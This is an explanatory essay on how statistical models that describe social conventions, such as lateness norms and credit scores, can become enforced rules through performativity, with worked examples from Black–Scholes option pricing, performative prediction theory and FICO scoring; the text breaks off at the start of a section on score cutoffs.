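# When AI systems that model social conventions begin enforcing them as rules

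## Conventions, norms and rules, and what a model learns about them

Banks, employers and online platforms use statistical models to predict what people will do or to classify what they have already done. These models may predict whether a borrower will repay, estimate how long a task should take, or flag posts that resemble ones moderators removed. Such a model starts as a description of common practice, but it can become a requirement if the organisation running it treats its output as a standard and penalises people who miss it. Understanding this change depends on distinguishing between what people usually do, what they think people ought to do, and what a written rule requires.

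A group of friends invite one another to dinner for half past seven. At first most of them arrive at about a quarter to eight because that is when the bus comes. This is a habit, and nobody has an opinion about it. After some months the hosts begin to count on it and put the food in the oven later. A guest who arrives at half past seven now finds the host unprepared, so guests come at a quarter to eight because they expect everybody else to. Later, people start to mind when someone is much later than that. A guest who arrives at twenty past eight apologises, and if he doesn't, somebody remarks on it on the way home. Eventually the group starts meeting at a restaurant, which states on its booking page that it gives away any table still empty after twenty minutes and keeps the deposit. The accepted lateness has hardly changed, but people's reasons for keeping to it have, and so have the consequences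 of ignoring it.

### Habits, conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of convention in a 1969 book of that name. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population act in some recurring situation. R is a convention when the following hold, and when it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on):

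- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants general conformity to R, provided that at least all but one person conform;
- there is an alternative, incompatible with R, that everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one person followed it.

The last clause describes what is arbitrary about conventions. Eight o'clock would have worked as well for the friends as a quarter to eight if they had all settled on it. Lewis went on to allow for exceptions, and a looser definition is enough for most purposes: a convention is a regularity in behaviour that people keep to because they expect others to.

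Lewis's definition doesn't mention what anyone *ought* to do, but he thought conventions would tend to become norms anyway. He reasoned that once a convention is in place, other people expect and prefer that I conform, and I do better by conforming too. Someone who sees me break it therefore sees me act against their wishes and my own, and will be inclined to reproach or distrust me. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that even if conventions tend to become norms, that does not make normativity part of what a convention is. She also objected to the requirement that nearly everyone conform, since a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after a dinner party even though few people still send them. Her example matters for any attempt to infer conventions from behaviour, because counting the notes would not reveal that the convention exists.

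In psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates two meanings of "norm". The descriptive norm is what most people do, and the injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. People follow descriptive norms because they take what others do as evidence of what is sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect social penalties for breaking them. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of.

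To separate the influence of what others do from that of what society disapproves of, the researchers watched 139 visitors return to their cars in a hospital parking garage and find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with rubbish, and some visitors passed a confederate who dropped a handbill in front of them. When the confederate merely walked by, 32% of visitors littered the dirty floor and 14% the clean one. When he littered, which drew attention to the floor, 54% littered the dirty floor and 6% the clean one. The conditions varied the evidence of what others did and the attention it got, while society's disapproval of littering stayed the same. The firm result is that the gap between the dirty and clean floors widened when the confederate littered. The fall from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant by itself, and FORRT's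 *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the surroundings still mattered but even a single piece of litter could prompt more. In both studies, people shifted towards what looked common without anybody demanding it. This is one route to performativity, in which using a description changes the thing it describes.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that behaviour alone cannot identify a norm. She brushes her teeth whether or not others do, but she would not ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected her colleagues to go by seniority. Her chapter *The Rules We Live By* therefore defines social norms in terms of expectations. A social norm exists in a population when enough people know that a rule of behaviour applies to a type of situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe both that enough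 others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may sanction them if they don't. Bicchieri reserves the term for situations where people's interests partly conflict, such as when a guest would rather arrive late than miss the end of a film, but the host would like to eat.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished social rules from habits by the attitudes of the people who follow them. As Shapiro reconstructs the argument in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, a group can share a habit without noticing it. When a group has a social rule, its members treat the pattern as a standard for everybody, criticize departures from it, and regard that criticism as justified. Hart called this attitude of acceptance the internal point of view. It need not be a moral attitude, and Shapiro allows that a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. At the opposite extreme,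 Hart placed an observer who ignores attitudes and records only how often people comply and what happens to them when they don't.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Hart's social rules need not be written down, so they belong with injunctive norms. Lawyers often use "rule" more narrowly, for an explicit requirement that applies to every case meeting its stated conditions. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, and a driver doing 66 has broken it even on an empty road. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard. It states a principle, and an officer or a court decides afterwards whether the driver's speed was reasonable given the weather, the traffic and the road.

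Any rule is a generalisation, so a speed limit catches some drivers who endanger nobody and misses some who do. An official who dropped the limit whenever it gave a poor result would be treating it as a rule of thumb. Discretion is the freedom to make an exception or let a breach pass when applying a norm. A standard requires discretion, whereas a rule allows it only where someone is permitted to overlook a breach.

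Informal norms mostly resemble standards, and they are flexible for several reasons. One is that their limits are vague. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a legal norm specifies its conditions, whom it binds and the penalty, while a social norm is much less specific. None of the friends could name the minute at which late becomes rude. Another reason is that some norms cannot be put into words at all. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the example of the distance people keep from a conversation partner. People agree about particular cases but could not write down a single standard.

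Whether an act is appropriate also depends on the person's role. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that an act may suit a judge but not a litigant. The same is true of objecting to an act. A host can tease a guest for being late, but a newcomer at the table should not. Some breaches therefore pass because nobody present has the standing to complain.

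People also tolerate a good deal of deviance from norms. *The Rules We Live By* leaves open how much a norm can absorb, since that varies from norm to norm. It also describes norms that have exceptions. A duty to return gifts, for example, may not apply if the gift was a bribe. People often negotiate what sort of occasion they are at ("it was only drinks"). They also revise informal norms without announcing it, and among friends a few late evenings may be enough. No one person can change a norm among strangers, but Bicchieri cites smoking and sexual mores as norms that changed fast without anyone having to repeal them.

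But informal norms can also be severe. In Bicchieri's example, women who all dislike wearing a veil wear it anyway because each believes the others demand it. Discretion also tends to favour people with connections, so a stranger to the city may well prefer the restaurant's printed twenty-minute rule to a waiter's opinion of him.

### What the records contain

Imagine that the restaurant drops its printed limit and buys booking software with a predictive model inside. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. "Learning" means only that a computer adjusts those numbers during training until the outputs match past records as closely as possible. The software uses the day, the weather, the size of the party and the minutes late to estimate how late the next party will be. With common training methods, such an estimate approaches the average, or the share, among similar past cases.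 If 95 of 100 such parties came within 25 minutes, the model will put the chance of a later arrival near 5%. That estimate is a descriptive norm in numerical form, made from roughly the position of Hart's observer who ignores attitudes.

The restaurant could instead have the manager mark each arrival in its old bookings "acceptable" or "too late", and train the model to predict those marks. What the model learns is then closer to an injunctive norm, but it depends on who did the marking and what instructions they had. If several markers disagree, a single output will usually follow the majority. And if the manager excused a regular customer who was late because of a sick child, the record contains only the label "acceptable", not the reason.

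Text is richer because people complain, apologise and argue about fairness in writing, so a language model's training data includes expressions of the internal point of view. Leibo and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Researchers once expected such common-sense limits to be very hard to specify, but a language model already has the relevant knowledge from human text. Given enough context, it can therefore reproduce many exceptions rather than a crude average, provided that people wrote about them or acted on them often enough.

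Some norms hardly show up in behaviour. Bicchieri notes that when a prohibition works, there is usually nothing to observe. She also retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Reciprocity governed much of what they did, yet a log of their favours would have been nearly empty. People's beliefs about each other, by contrast, can make a norm look stronger than it is. In an Oregon study from the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A model trained on the landlords' answers about themselves would differ sharply from one trained on their guesses about others, and neither dataset shows which of the two is "the norm".

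The fact that a behaviour is common is weak evidence that it is right, and may not even be evidence of a norm. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) take an example from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same pool, the landscape explains the behaviour. They count a regularity as a norm only if the community maintains it socially and could have settled on a different one. They also cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages. Within each village, almost everyone divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed from village to village. A model that pooled this data without recording the village would return the most common division, or an average, and present many of the villages as deviant.

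People can condemn a regularity in their own behavior, even when it is real and local. Bicchieri describes a culture where the law forbids bribing officials and many people personally disapprove of it, yet bribery is so widespread and tolerated that the most accurate forecast is that the next applicant will pay a bribe.

Pure coordination problems are the one exception. If most people drive on the right, that is an excellent reason to drive on the right. But the reason comes from each driver's wish to avoid a crash, and it doesn't carry over to practices where doing the same as others matters little or where the common practice does harm. People apply it to those practices anyway, and Bicchieri thinks the habit of treating whatever is usual as right runs deep. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) deny that statistical regularity amounts to normativity. On their account, a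 machine's output gains normative force, if it does, only through what people and institutions do with it, so the tests for when a common practice has become a required one have to be based on those actions.

### The thesis in five steps

If Lewis was right, conventions turn into norms without computers. Any claim about a model's effect therefore needs a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how the practice would have developed without the model. The thesis is that a model of a convention can help turn it into an enforced rule through the following steps, each of which could fail.

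1. **A model learns a regularity.** The software picks up how late parties usually are. This fails if the outputs predict fresh cases no better than a guess. It also fails if the labels came from a written policy, because the model is then copying a rule that already existed.

2. **Someone uses the output as a requirement.** The restaurant sets a threshold, the value of a score at which treatment changes, and releases the table at 25 minutes because 95% of parties arrive by then. Evidence against this step would be staff who glance at the estimate and treat parties on either side of the threshold alike, or an equally strict limit from before the software came.

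3. **Deviations bring a penalty.** A party that arrives after 26 minutes loses its table and deposit. If such parties fare no worse than similar parties just inside the limit, the requirement exists only on paper. If they fared as badly when waiters decided, the penalty owes nothing to the model.

4. **People conform.** Guests set out earlier. Arrival times that stay where they were would count against this, as would an equal shift at comparable restaurants without the software. So would guests who change only the record, for instance by sending one friend ahead to check in for an absent party.

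5. **The practice loses variation and exceptions.** The name for this is hardening: less tolerated variation, fewer exceptions, surer penalties, slower revision. Arrivals bunch together, the waiter can no longer hold a table for the regular with the sick child, and the limit stays at 25 minutes after the city's trains have slowed down. The step fails if arrivals remain as spread out as before, exceptions as frequent and the limit as easy to change. A model could even loosen a practice, if the restaurant retrained it on new records more often than a manager would have rethought the limit.

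The steps need not all occur, or occur in this order. The visitors in the parking garage tended to do what looked common, even though no one would fine them for doing otherwise. A practice might become less varied in the same way, simply because people imitate a model's output, without any threshold or penalty.

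## Performativity: descriptions that change what they describe

Sociologists use the word "performativity" for the way that using a description can change the thing described. They took the word from the Oxford philosopher J.L. Austin, who meant something narrower, and part of the dispute over performativity is about how broadly the word can be applied. Since 2020, computer scientists have also developed a mathematical version for models that learn from data.

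### Promises and bank runs

MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, an essay in New Left Review, begins with a 1956 BBC radio talk in which Austin explained the word "performative". He was attacking the view that the only interesting thing about a sentence is whether it is true. A bride who says "I do" is getting married, and it would be odd to call her words a report of the marriage. Similarly, "I apologise" is an apology and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is a bet. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can misfire. If the bride already has a husband, or the officiant has no authority to marry people, she isn't married by saying the words.

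In 1948, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton had described a different way for words to come true, the self-fulfilling prophecy. Depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. The prediction causes the failure only through what depositors believe and do, so it would have no effect if nobody listened.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two kinds of hospital model in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. If a model gives a patient a high risk of readmission soon after discharge, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient whom a model gives a high risk of dying, and he then dies. Comparing the forecasts with patient records will therefore make the readmission model look less accurate than it is and the mortality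 model look more accurate than it is.

### MacKenzie's four grades

The French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's word to economics. He wrote in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". By economics he meant accounting and marketing as well as the academic subject. As it stands the claim is hard to test, because it could mean that traders have read some economics or that economists created the market. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, split it into grades:

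- **Generic performativity:** market participants or regulators use some piece of economics, such as a model or a procedure.
- **Effective performativity:** their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- **Barnesian performativity:** their use of it makes the economy more like the description. The name refers to the sociologist Barry Barnes, who pointed out that a metal disc is money because people collectively treat it as money.
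- **Counterperformativity:** their use of it makes the economy less like the description.

Observing that people use a theory is enough to establish generic performativity, but establishing effective performativity requires a comparison with what would have happened without the theory. For example, the critics Mirowski and Nik-Khah suggested that game theory was a gloss on the American radio spectrum auctions, which would have ended much the same without it.

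MacKenzie had reasons for not simply using Merton's phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". Such a prophecy works through belief, whereas a formula in a computer program or an office procedure can have effects even if its users doubt it or don't know it is there. The phrase also suggests that the belief was false or arbitrary to start with, which MacKenzie didn't want to imply about financial theory.

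### The Black–Scholes formula before and after 1987

MacKenzie's main case is the formula for pricing options that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, using an argument that Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, had helped them improve. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, up to a certain date. A trader who keeps adjusting a holding of shares and borrowed money can copy the option's payoff exactly. If the option costs more than the copy, she can sell the option, buy the copy and keep the difference without risk. Such trades, known as arbitrage, push the two prices together.

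The formula uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how widely its price swings. All of these except volatility can be observed directly. To test the formula, a researcher can run it backwards to find the implied volatility, which is the volatility that would justify an option's market price. Options on the same share with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price, because the share is the same. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should therefore be a flat line.

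At first the formula fitted only roughly. Black and Scholes tested it on a New York broker's records and found systematic errors, and prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, were even further off. By the second half of the 1970s the gaps had become too small to matter economically. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, attributes this partly to traders' use of the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they could use to find an option that was overpriced relative to another on the same share. They then sold the overpriced option and bought the cheaper one, which narrowed the gap. The traders were therefore looking for the same departures from the flat line that researchers would later use to test the formula.

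The market also came to resemble the formula's assumptions. Black and Scholes had assumed trading without fees and unlimited borrowing at a time when commissions were high and American rules restricted buying shares on credit. Regulators later exempted options dealers from those restrictions as long as they held roughly the number of shares that the theory prescribed. The theory also made options respectable. The exchange's lawyer recalled that after Black–Scholes, "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options." *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes from this evidence that the theory succeeded because markets changed and traders used it in arbitrage, not because it described price patterns that already existed.

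In *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994), the economist Mark Rubinstein measured how closely the formula fit market prices. He took pairs of options that differed only in strike price and searched for the single volatility that brought the formula closest to both prices. Whatever the true volatility, the formula must misprice at least one of the two options by at least the error that remains.

| Period | Options | Minimum error |
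|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Shares of 30 companies | about 2% |
| 1986 | S&P 500 index | 0.7% |
| 1987 | S&P 500 index | 1.6% |
| 1988 | S&P 500 index | 7.0% |
| 1989 | S&P 500 index | 7.7% |
| 1990 | S&P 500 index | 11.2% |
| 1991 | S&P 500 index | 13.1% |
| 1992 | S&P 500 index | 15.3% |

The index figures are medians over each year's trading days, for strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index. In 1986 implied volatility was nearly flat across strikes, at about 18.5% for the low ones and 17% for the high ones. In 1992 it was 19% for the low strikes and 12.5% for the high ones. The series starts too late to show the early improvement, for which MacKenzie relies on other tests, but it dates the breakdown well.

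On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index lost about 20% and futures contracts on it lost 29%. The Black-Scholes formula assumes that share prices move in many small random steps, and on that assumption a fall in the futures this large has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Afterwards traders paid much more for options that protect against a collapse, a pattern Rubinstein called "crash-o-phobia".

MacKenzie and Bamford treat the crash as their prime example of counterperformativity, in which using a model produces events that contradict it. A model that merely fits badly doesn't qualify. Investors who followed option theory to protect their portfolios had to sell as prices fell, and their selling could push prices down further than the theory allowed for. This mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from Rubinstein's figures how much of the fall it caused. Option prices could also have changed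 afterward simply because traders had learned that crashes happen, whatever had caused this one.

### Objections to the case

The formula and the Chicago exchange arrived in the same year, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares American brokers' quotes from 1873 to 1875, a century before the formula, with prices from 2001 to 2004. Implied volatility already varied with the strike price in the 1870s, much as it does now, but its overall level was much higher. For a share with an actual volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that implied volatility fell from 54% in the old market to 36% on a modern exchange. Because the gap between implied and actual volatility narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, he attributes most of the change to the exchange and a smaller part to the formula.

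This weakens the claim that the formula brought prices down to a sensible level. It weakens the claim about the flat line less, and may even support it. If traders without a formula produce a slope, then the near-flat line of 1986 needs explaining, and a good possible explanation is that traders were all using the same formula.

Brisset (2017) goes further in *On Performativity*, arguing that the formula never became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the formula. One reply is that Barnesian performativity only requires the world to become *more* like the model, and in 1986 option prices passed the flat-line test easily. But Brisset has a point about that theory, and MacKenzie concedes much of it. Option prices moved towards the formula, but the theory's assumption about how share prices move became no truer. The good fit was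 therefore poor evidence about share prices, because it came partly from traders using the formula.

The sociologist Kieran Healy wondered whether the formula caught on because it worked. MacKenzie himself had imagined Black and Scholes making an algebra mistake that doubled every price. Traders who relied on this version would have lost money to those who didn't, and the mistaken formula would soon have gone out of use. Healy takes this to mean that traders' use of the formula cannot by itself explain its success, because the formula also had to be one that people could use without going broke.

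Social conventions often lack this safeguard because they are arbitrary in Lewis's sense, so a wrong number can become accurate far more easily than it could in a financial market. If a restaurant's website wrongly said that most guests come 25 minutes late, guests who believed it could all start doing so, and nobody would make money by proving them wrong.

In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013) sets the evidence aside and objects to the word "performativity" itself. He argues that saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, whereas publishing a formula only causes things to happen, through the many people who learn, apply and argue about it. Austin had drawn this distinction himself: a man who says he will shoot someone makes a threat *in* saying it and causes alarm *by* saying it. Mäki adds that if any useful theory "performs" whatever people do with it, then physics performs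 bridges. He also rejects a defence by the philosopher Francesco Guala, who compared the authority of economics to that of a priest pronouncing a couple married. Mäki objects that the priest's words create the marriage, while a textbook that describes people as selfish can at most encourage its readers to be selfish.

Mäki is right about Austin, and MacKenzie had already stopped calling his strongest grade "Austinian". The bridge example works against generic and effective performativity, which are broad enough to include bridges. It doesn't work against the Barnesian kind, because gravity doesn't become more Newtonian when engineers use Newton's laws. Mäki's distinction is also useful for rules. When a restaurant manager announces that she will give tables away after 25 minutes, the announcement creates the rule, just as "I promise" creates a promise. If diners then arrive earlier, that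 is an effect of the announcement. An estimate from booking software doesn't become a rule until somebody with authority adopts it.

### Looping effects, Goodhart's law and ordinary influence

The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about "looping effects" in the classification of people. Psychiatrists describe a disorder, people diagnosed with it come to see themselves differently and change their behavior, and the psychiatrists then have to revise the description. MacKenzie cites this as an idea related to performativity. But Hacking's typical cases depend on people responding to a label for themselves, while the option traders were responding to a price. Looping also tends to make a description out of date, whereas Barnesian performativity makes the description more accurate.

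Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, illustrate it with parents who learn that a model for predicting students' success counts the books at home, and so buy more books. The number of books then becomes less informative about the family. This is a kind of counterperformativity in which people deliberately aim at the measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative effects can also occur without such an aim. Drivers who take the route their navigation system predicts will be fastest may congest that route, though none of them is trying to fool the system.

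A model can also affect a practice through something other than its output. If a restaurant's booking software is so expensive that the owner closes on Mondays, the software has changed when people dine. Any other program at that price would have had the same effect, so this is ordinary causal influence. Performativity requires that people would have acted differently if the model had produced a different answer, say 15 minutes instead of 25. The Barnesian grade also requires that their actions make the answer more accurate, and the counterperformative grade requires that they make it less accurate.

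### The mathematics of performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would react to a published forecast and so upset it. Herbert Simon answered him in a 1954 paper, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did so in another that year. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of their argument. Let ŷ be a published prediction between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome, also between 0 and 1, once people have reacted to it. If R is continuous, its graph has no jumps and must meet the diagonal of the square somewhere. At that point R(ŷ) = ŷ, so the published prediction comes true. For example, if a candidate would win 30% of the vote after a forecast of zero, and each extra point in the forecast brings her half a point more, then a forecast of 60% comes true.

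Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues extended this to machine learning in 2020. Write θ for the adjustable numbers in a model and z for a single case, such as a booking together with how late the party was. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on that case. The model's risk on a population of cases D is its average loss:

Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over cases z drawn from D

Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. In performative prediction it depends on the model in use, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once an organisation deploys model θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population it has itself brought about:

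PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Since θ appears twice, an organisation can make this number small in two ways. It can predict the existing population better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or shift the population towards one that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces. In symbols, θ* is stable if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. A stable model may not be optimal, because another model would have produced different data, which nobody has collected, and might have had lower risk on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

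Organisations usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit the next model to those data, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε, the sensitivity,** limits how strongly the population reacts. If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two populations is the average distance by which cases must move to turn one into the other.
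- **γ, the strong convexity,** is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes. The larger it is, the more firmly the data pin down the best model.
- **β, the smoothness,** limits how much the slope of the loss, as θ varies, can change when a case changes by one unit.

The condition works because it ensures that each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Since each loss curves upwards by at least γ, the best models for the two populations are at most (εβ/γ)d apart, which is less than d when ε is smaller than γ/β. Retraining leaves the stable point unchanged, so after k rounds a model's distance from it is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times what it was at the start. If the condition fails, retraining may still settle,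 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose the restaurant publishes one number, its guests' average lateness, and measures loss as half the squared error. Then γ and β both equal 1, and the condition is that ε is below 1. If guests come 8 minutes late plus half the published number, ε is 0.5. Starting from a published 20 minutes, retraining gives 18, 17, 16.5 and so on, approaching 16. If guests instead come 8 minutes late plus 1.2 times the published number, the figures go from 20 to 32 to 46.4 and keep growing.

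### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

The theorem assumes that people react smoothly, but they often don't. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes this assumption for cases where predictions change outcomes but not the features that the model uses. Perdomo's standard of accuracy is calibration. For example, the event should happen in 30% of the cases given a 30% chance. He requires calibration within many groups of cases as well as overall.

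Computer scientists already had algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, and a population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than such an adversary. Perdomo showed how to turn the forecasts from one of these algorithms into a single, partly random predictor whose calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. This works even if the population's reactions change abruptly, provided the outcomes stay within fixed bounds. In this sense accurate prediction of social events is always achievable, so Morgenstern was too pessimistic.

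Perdomo also proved that such a predictor can be perfectly calibrated, explain none of the variation in outcomes, and have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose a dining club publishes the chance that its next dinner will take place. All the members come if the published chance is above 50%, and all stay at home if it is below 50%. If it is exactly 50%, they toss a coin to decide. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, and the club cannot find a better one from data it collects while publishing 50%. Yet the 50% forecast has an average squared error of 0.25, which is worse than any other forecast. A forecast of 90% would have an error of only 0.01, and a forecast of 100% would be right every time.

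A forecast of 0% would also prove accurate, by ending the dinners. The members can't choose between 0% and 100% on accuracy alone, so they have to decide whether they want to have dinner. The same difficulty arises wherever a forecast affects something people care about. Fybish and Susnjak describe one school of thought that would judge models partly by the good they do and another that would correct for the models' effects. They cite the critic Khosrowi, who finds both unsatisfactory because the first may damage a model's credibility and the second may remove beneficial effects.

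### When the spread shrinks

A forecast can also gain accuracy by making people more alike. Imagine a large group whose members come to dinner 20 minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The restaurant's software publishes the average, and before the next dinner each person moves 30% of the way towards it. Someone who used to come 30 minutes late now comes 27 minutes late, and someone who came 10 minutes late now comes 13 minutes late. The rule is

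new lateness = 0.7 × old lateness + 0.3 × 20

The average stays at 20. Everybody's distance from it shrinks by 30% each time, so the standard deviation falls from 10 to 7, then to 4.9 and 3.4.

The software predicts 20 minutes for everybody at every dinner. Its typical error equals the standard deviation, so after three dinners the error has fallen by about two-thirds. After the first dinner alone, the mean squared error has dropped from 100 to 49, entirely because of steering. The software has learned nothing, since it still can't tell a punctual guest from a late one and explains none of the remaining variation. A manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly think it was improving. Retraining would not reveal the problem, because it would produce 20 again.

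The basic theory assumes that a given model always produces the same population, so it needs an extension to cover this example. Here the spread narrows each time the same number is published, because people start from where they were at the last dinner.

In reality, late buses and new people keep adding variation. Suppose that before each dinner they add independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Independent variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the new variance is 0.49 times the old one plus 25.

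| Dinners after publication | Standard deviation, no fresh variation | Standard deviation, with fresh variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Long run | 0 | 7.0 |

The spread settles where the variance v satisfies v = 0.49v + 25. This gives v ≈ 49, or a standard deviation of about 7 minutes. With a 30% pull, the final spread is always about 1.4 times the fresh variation.

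The second version also shows why a counterfactual baseline matters. If the spread had been steady at 10 minutes before the software arrived, despite the same fresh variation, people must already have been moving about 13% of the way towards the average each time by copying one another. The software raised that to 30%, which in the long run reduced the spread from 10 minutes to 7. Anyone who ignored the earlier copying would misjudge the software's effect.

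Now suppose a faulty clock makes the software publish 25 minutes when the true average is 20. After one dinner, the average has moved to 21.5. If the staff then repair the clock and retrain the software, it correctly publishes 21.5, and the group stays there because nothing moves it back to 20. The fault's effect on the practice therefore outlasts the repair. If nobody notices the fault, the average keeps climbing towards 25, so the published figure gradually becomes accurate.

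### Obligation and penalty

The distribution D(θ) describes what people do after an organisation deploys a model, but not why. Suppose guests' arrival times change in exactly the same way at two restaurants. One only publishes the average lateness, and guests drift towards it. The other gives late parties' tables away and keeps their deposits. Both have the same D(θ), sensitivity and performative risk. A guest who comes 40 minutes late because his child is ill adds the same large error to both calculations, though only one restaurant keeps his deposit. The loss function measures the software's errors and has no term for what happens to him, whereas even Hart's observer would have recorded the lost deposit.

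The theory also does not distinguish between doing something unusual and doing something wrong. An option trader who ignored the Black–Scholes formula in 1980 might well have lost money to traders who used it. But he had broken no rule, nobody was entitled to reproach him, and he could keep ignoring it as long as he could afford to. An applicant whom a bank turns down for scoring below its credit cutoff is in a different position, because someone at the bank made the score a condition of the loan.

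## Credit scoring: how a prediction became a cutoff

When a bank turns down an applicant because of her credit score, it relies on a formula that estimates how likely people with records like hers are to pay late, and on a cutoff below which applicants are rejected. The formula and the cutoff are chosen by different people, and the cutoff may come from the bank or from a company that buys its loans. The best-known cutoff in American mortgage lending is 620. It began as advice in the 1990s, became part of the software that lenders use, and then became a fixed minimum. The company that set that minimum dropped it in November 2025.

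### The scorecard

In the first half of the twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan usually had to convince a loan officer, who relied on an interview, references and his own opinion of the applicant's character. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company, a California firm that offered lenders a statistical substitute. The sociologist Martha Poon tells its history in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007). The company built each of its early scorecards for a single lender, using that lender's files. Its staff sorted old accounts into good and bad and worked out which answers on the application form were more common among the good ones. The scorecard gave points for each answer, and a clerk added them up and compared the total with the lender's cutoff.

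Lenders bought scorecards to get a cutoff, so the prediction and the requirement arrived together. Scorecards therefore fit poorly with the thesis, in which a model first describes a practice and someone later turns that description into a requirement. The number of lenders sharing the same cutoff changed later, as did the room it left for a second opinion.

The scoring formula contains no cutoff. Scores are usually scaled so that a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of repayment by a fixed amount. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 at a score of 620 and double every 20 points. Then 1 borrower in 6 fails to repay at 600, 1 in 11 at 620 and 1 in 21 at 640. The failure rate falls only from about 9.4% at 619 to 9.1% at 620, so a lender has to choose its cutoff on other grounds, such as how many bad loans it can afford.

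Lenders also build scorecards using repayment data only from people who got loans. If a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, its records won't show that the scorecard was wrong.

In 1989 the company introduced a general score, now called FICO, which any lender could buy. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, explain that it ranks people by the probability of a bad credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. It uses credit history and ignores income and assets. They cite a study by researchers at Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages, in which the score's predictive power dropped by about a quarter over three to five years, while American mortgages commonly run for thirty years.

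### From advice to a minimum

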